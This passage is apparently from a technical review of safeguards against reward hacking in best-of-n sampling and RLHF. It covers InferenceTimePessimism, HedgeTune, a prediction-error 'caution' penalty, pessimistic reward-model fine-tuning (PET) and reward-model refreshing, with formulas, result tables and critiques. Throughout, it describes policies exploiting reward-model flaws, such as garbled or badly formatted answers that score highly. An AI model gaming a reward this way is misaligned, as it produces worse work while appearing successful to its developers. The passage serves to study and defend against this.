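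The ideal version of this rule maximises the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the reference policy's answers. Because this penalty squares the ratio, it is especially severe when a policy makes a rare answer much more likely. It also requires fewer samples than a KL penalty, for which sampling from the tilted policy by statistical rejection sampling can take about $e^{1/\beta}$ answers, or 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. This rule needs a number roughly proportional to $1/\beta$.

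With the best $\beta$, the gap is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Best-of-n can't match this in general, even with the best n, because its worst-case gap shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Making $\varepsilon$ eight times smaller shrinks the worst-case gap eightfold under the new rule but only fourfold under best-of-n. For a fixed $\beta$, drawing more answers never weakens the guarantee, but the actual results can still get worse if they started out better than the guarantee.

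The best $\beta$ is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but developers know neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$, so they have to tune $\beta$. Huang and colleagues tested the new rule at the best $\beta$ they found but left best-of-n at an untuned n of 8,192, so the comparison favours the new rule. The table shows how much each method changed Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
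|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. Across three benchmarks, it had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rule could add little because these benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal in that case. Proofs marked for their reasoning would be a harder test.

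### Finding the best setting with gold labels

A developer who keeps ordinary best-of-n can instead try to stop at the n where the gold reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues analyse why it peaks. As n grows, best-of-n selects answers from steadily higher percentiles of the proxy score. If the gold reward rises up to some percentile and falls beyond it, the selected answers first get better and then worse.

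Suppose the gold reward equals the percentile up to 0.95, but every answer above that is worthless. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then

$$\int_0^{0.95} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

It rises from 0.45 for a single answer to a peak of 0.62 at n = 4, then falls to 0.39 at n = 16.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any gold reward with a limited range has at most one turning point as n grows. This seems too general. With the flaw that always adds 10 points, discussed earlier, the gold reward rises, falls and then recovers, even if it is capped at extreme values. A single peak does follow if the average gold reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, rises and then falls only once.

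Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of answers that have both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates the average gold reward $g(u)$ at each percentile, and solves

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected gold reward changes with n. In the example above, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to 4. The curve can have more than one turning point, so a developer should also plot all of it, which requires no further labels.

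HedgeTune can also set the temperature in soft best-of-n or the average number of draws in Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson alone doesn't prevent reward hacking, since its gold reward also rose and then fell in the experiments. But it closely approximates the tilted policy, so the point where its gold reward peaks could indicate how far reinforcement learning should go, if training came close to its ideal result.

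In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy reward match the gold reward except on the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% higher gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model. Tuning the temperature avoided the fall in gold reward. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting applied no selection.

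The gold labels can come from people, a strong LLM judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The developer needs them only once, but a new policy or a different mix of prompts could move the peak of the best-of-n curve. Large values of n are also hard to calibrate. Among 1,000 randomly chosen answers, only about one falls in the top 0.1%, the range that matters most for best-of-1,000, so it makes sense to label additional high-scoring answers. Tuning n can't raise the peak, so a developer with a poor reward model will still get a poor result.

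### Penalising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism limits how likely any answer can become, whether or not the reward model has misjudged it. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative and instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unusual.

Their method, called caution, adds a second network, the predictor. It learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, taken from one of its middle layers. Yu and colleagues train the predictor on typical answers sampled from the policy, so it should make small errors on similar answers and larger errors on strange ones. If $T(x,y)$ is the reward model's representation and $P(x,y)$ the prediction, the adjusted score is

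$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

Caution penalises answers for prediction error, then selects the one with the highest adjusted score. The idea comes from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which instead reward a system for reaching situations where its predictions are poor.

Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward score. An older method that favours answers close to the others in the sample is much slower for large samples, because its computation grows with the square of the sample size.

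Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
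| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the drop in accuracy that occurred as n grew. It also raised peak accuracy, which tuning n can't do. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily with n, but their figures show a slight fall from the peak.

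On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward model. At n = 512 on BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model's score to the penalty halved the accuracy. Unless the policy's accuracy with one sample was below 2%, the reward model tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones there. A developer in this position needs a different reward model more than a safeguard. Yu and colleagues had chosen this reward model, OASST, because it performed better on GSM8K than two newer ones of similar size, which also got worse at large n.

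Part of the gain from using the penalty alone may come from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a few lines of code could detect. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer also ignored the instruction to give the final number in a set format, while the correct one followed it. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems, most answers contain the right number but some lack the required format, and the penalty filters these out. A useful control would be to discard badly formatted answers and then run ordinary best-of-n.

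Other tests suggest that the penalty works well only when the predictor learns to match the reward model's representation. When it learned to match a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. The largest predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones but led to slightly worse selections. Yu and colleagues think the largest predictors also became good at predicting unusual answers, which made their error a weaker signal that an answer was unusual.

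They also prove that caution outperforms best-of-n in a simplified setting where the reward model errs only on features unrelated to quality. Real errors may not be limited to those features. An original solution can look as unfamiliar as an exploit, and the penalty then lowers both scores.

Caution also can't detect reward model errors that affect familiar kinds of answers. If one answer in five has a confident tone that the reward model overrates, the predictor will have been trained on thousands of confident answers and will penalise them very little. InferenceTimePessimism doesn't solve this problem either, because at $\beta = 0.1$ it can make an answer 11 times as likely, which is more than enough to make a common trait nearly universal.

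### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$\bar r(\text{best-of-}n\text{ answers}) - \bar r(\text{reference answers}) + w \cdot \text{preference loss},$$

where $\bar r$ is an average score, the preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on human comparisons, and $w$ sets its weight. At each step, the developer samples n answers to each prompt, finds the one with the highest current score, and adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to an ordinary answer. The preference loss keeps the model in agreement with the human comparisons.

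Suppose a garbled summary scores 6.0 because of a flaw that no comparison in the training data covers. Training can lower that score to 1.0 without increasing the reward model's preference loss. If a good summary scores 4.0 because labellers preferred many summaries like it, lowering its score would make the model worse at predicting their preferences. High scores should therefore fall further when the comparisons don't support them.

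Xu and colleagues prove that selection with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover well. They also prove that the possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the gold reward exactly.

They tested PET on summarisation with Pythia models of 1 billion parameters. An LLM judge compared the selected summaries with human-written ones. (One caption attributes these results to film reviews, but the paper's introduction gives the same figures for summaries.)

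| n | Win rate with the ordinary reward model | Win rate with the pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET chose better summaries than the ordinary reward model at every n, but this is weak evidence that it prevents reward hacking in selection. The ordinary model's results were still improving at n = 128, so there was no decline for PET to prevent, and PET's lead had narrowed from 9.8 points to 2.6.

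The reinforcement learning test is more convincing. PPO without a KL penalty had a win rate of only 7.2% when trained with the ordinary reward model, compared with 40.8% with the pessimistic one. But PPO with a KL penalty had a win rate of 40.2% with the ordinary reward model, so PET mostly replaced one safeguard with another. PET takes more compute during training because the developer must generate many answers per prompt, usually 64 in these experiments. Using the finished reward model takes no more compute than before.

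### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

Retraining the reward model between rounds on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers provides information about which unfamiliar answers people would like. PET can lower suspicious scores, but it doesn't provide this information. If the comparisons include answers that the current reward model ranks first, they help expose its mistakes.

In the earlier example of repeated rounds, a flaw occurred once in 500 answers from the original policy. Labellers making 1,000 comparisons (2,000 answers) will therefore see it about four times. After one ideal round of best-of-16 and training, they will see it about 60 times per 1,000 comparisons, and after two rounds about 800 times. If they dislike the flaw, the retrained reward model has many more examples from which to learn that preference.

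Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of best-of-8 summaries were an early version of this method. Its main drawback is the human labour it requires. Xu and colleagues note that collecting preferences during training can cover good policies that a fixed dataset misses, but costs more because the data must be produced on demand. Refreshing too rarely is also a problem, since by the third round in the example almost every answer would have the flaw, and labellers would have few good answers for comparison.

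### Tests on larger models

The four newer methods have support only from experiments with small policies.

| Safeguard | Largest policy tested | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | 7 billion parameters | Many samples per prompt and a tuned $\beta$ |
| HedgeTune | 1.4 billion | Gold scores for a sample of answers |
| Caution | 3 billion | A predictor trained on typical answers |
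| PET | 1 billion | Human comparisons and many samples per prompt during fine-tuning |

The reward models were small too, which may make the safeguards look more useful than they would be to a large developer. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had less overoptimisation, and Huang and colleagues' rule gained nothing on GSM8K with the two largest reward models they tried. But repeated rounds of selection and training may increase optimisation to the point where even a good reward model fails.

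Updating the reward model with new comparisons is the safeguard that is clearly part of published recipes for large models. Meta did this for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. The policies, training data and reward models all changed between rounds, so the improvement from one version to the next doesn't show how much reward hacking the new comparisons prevented.
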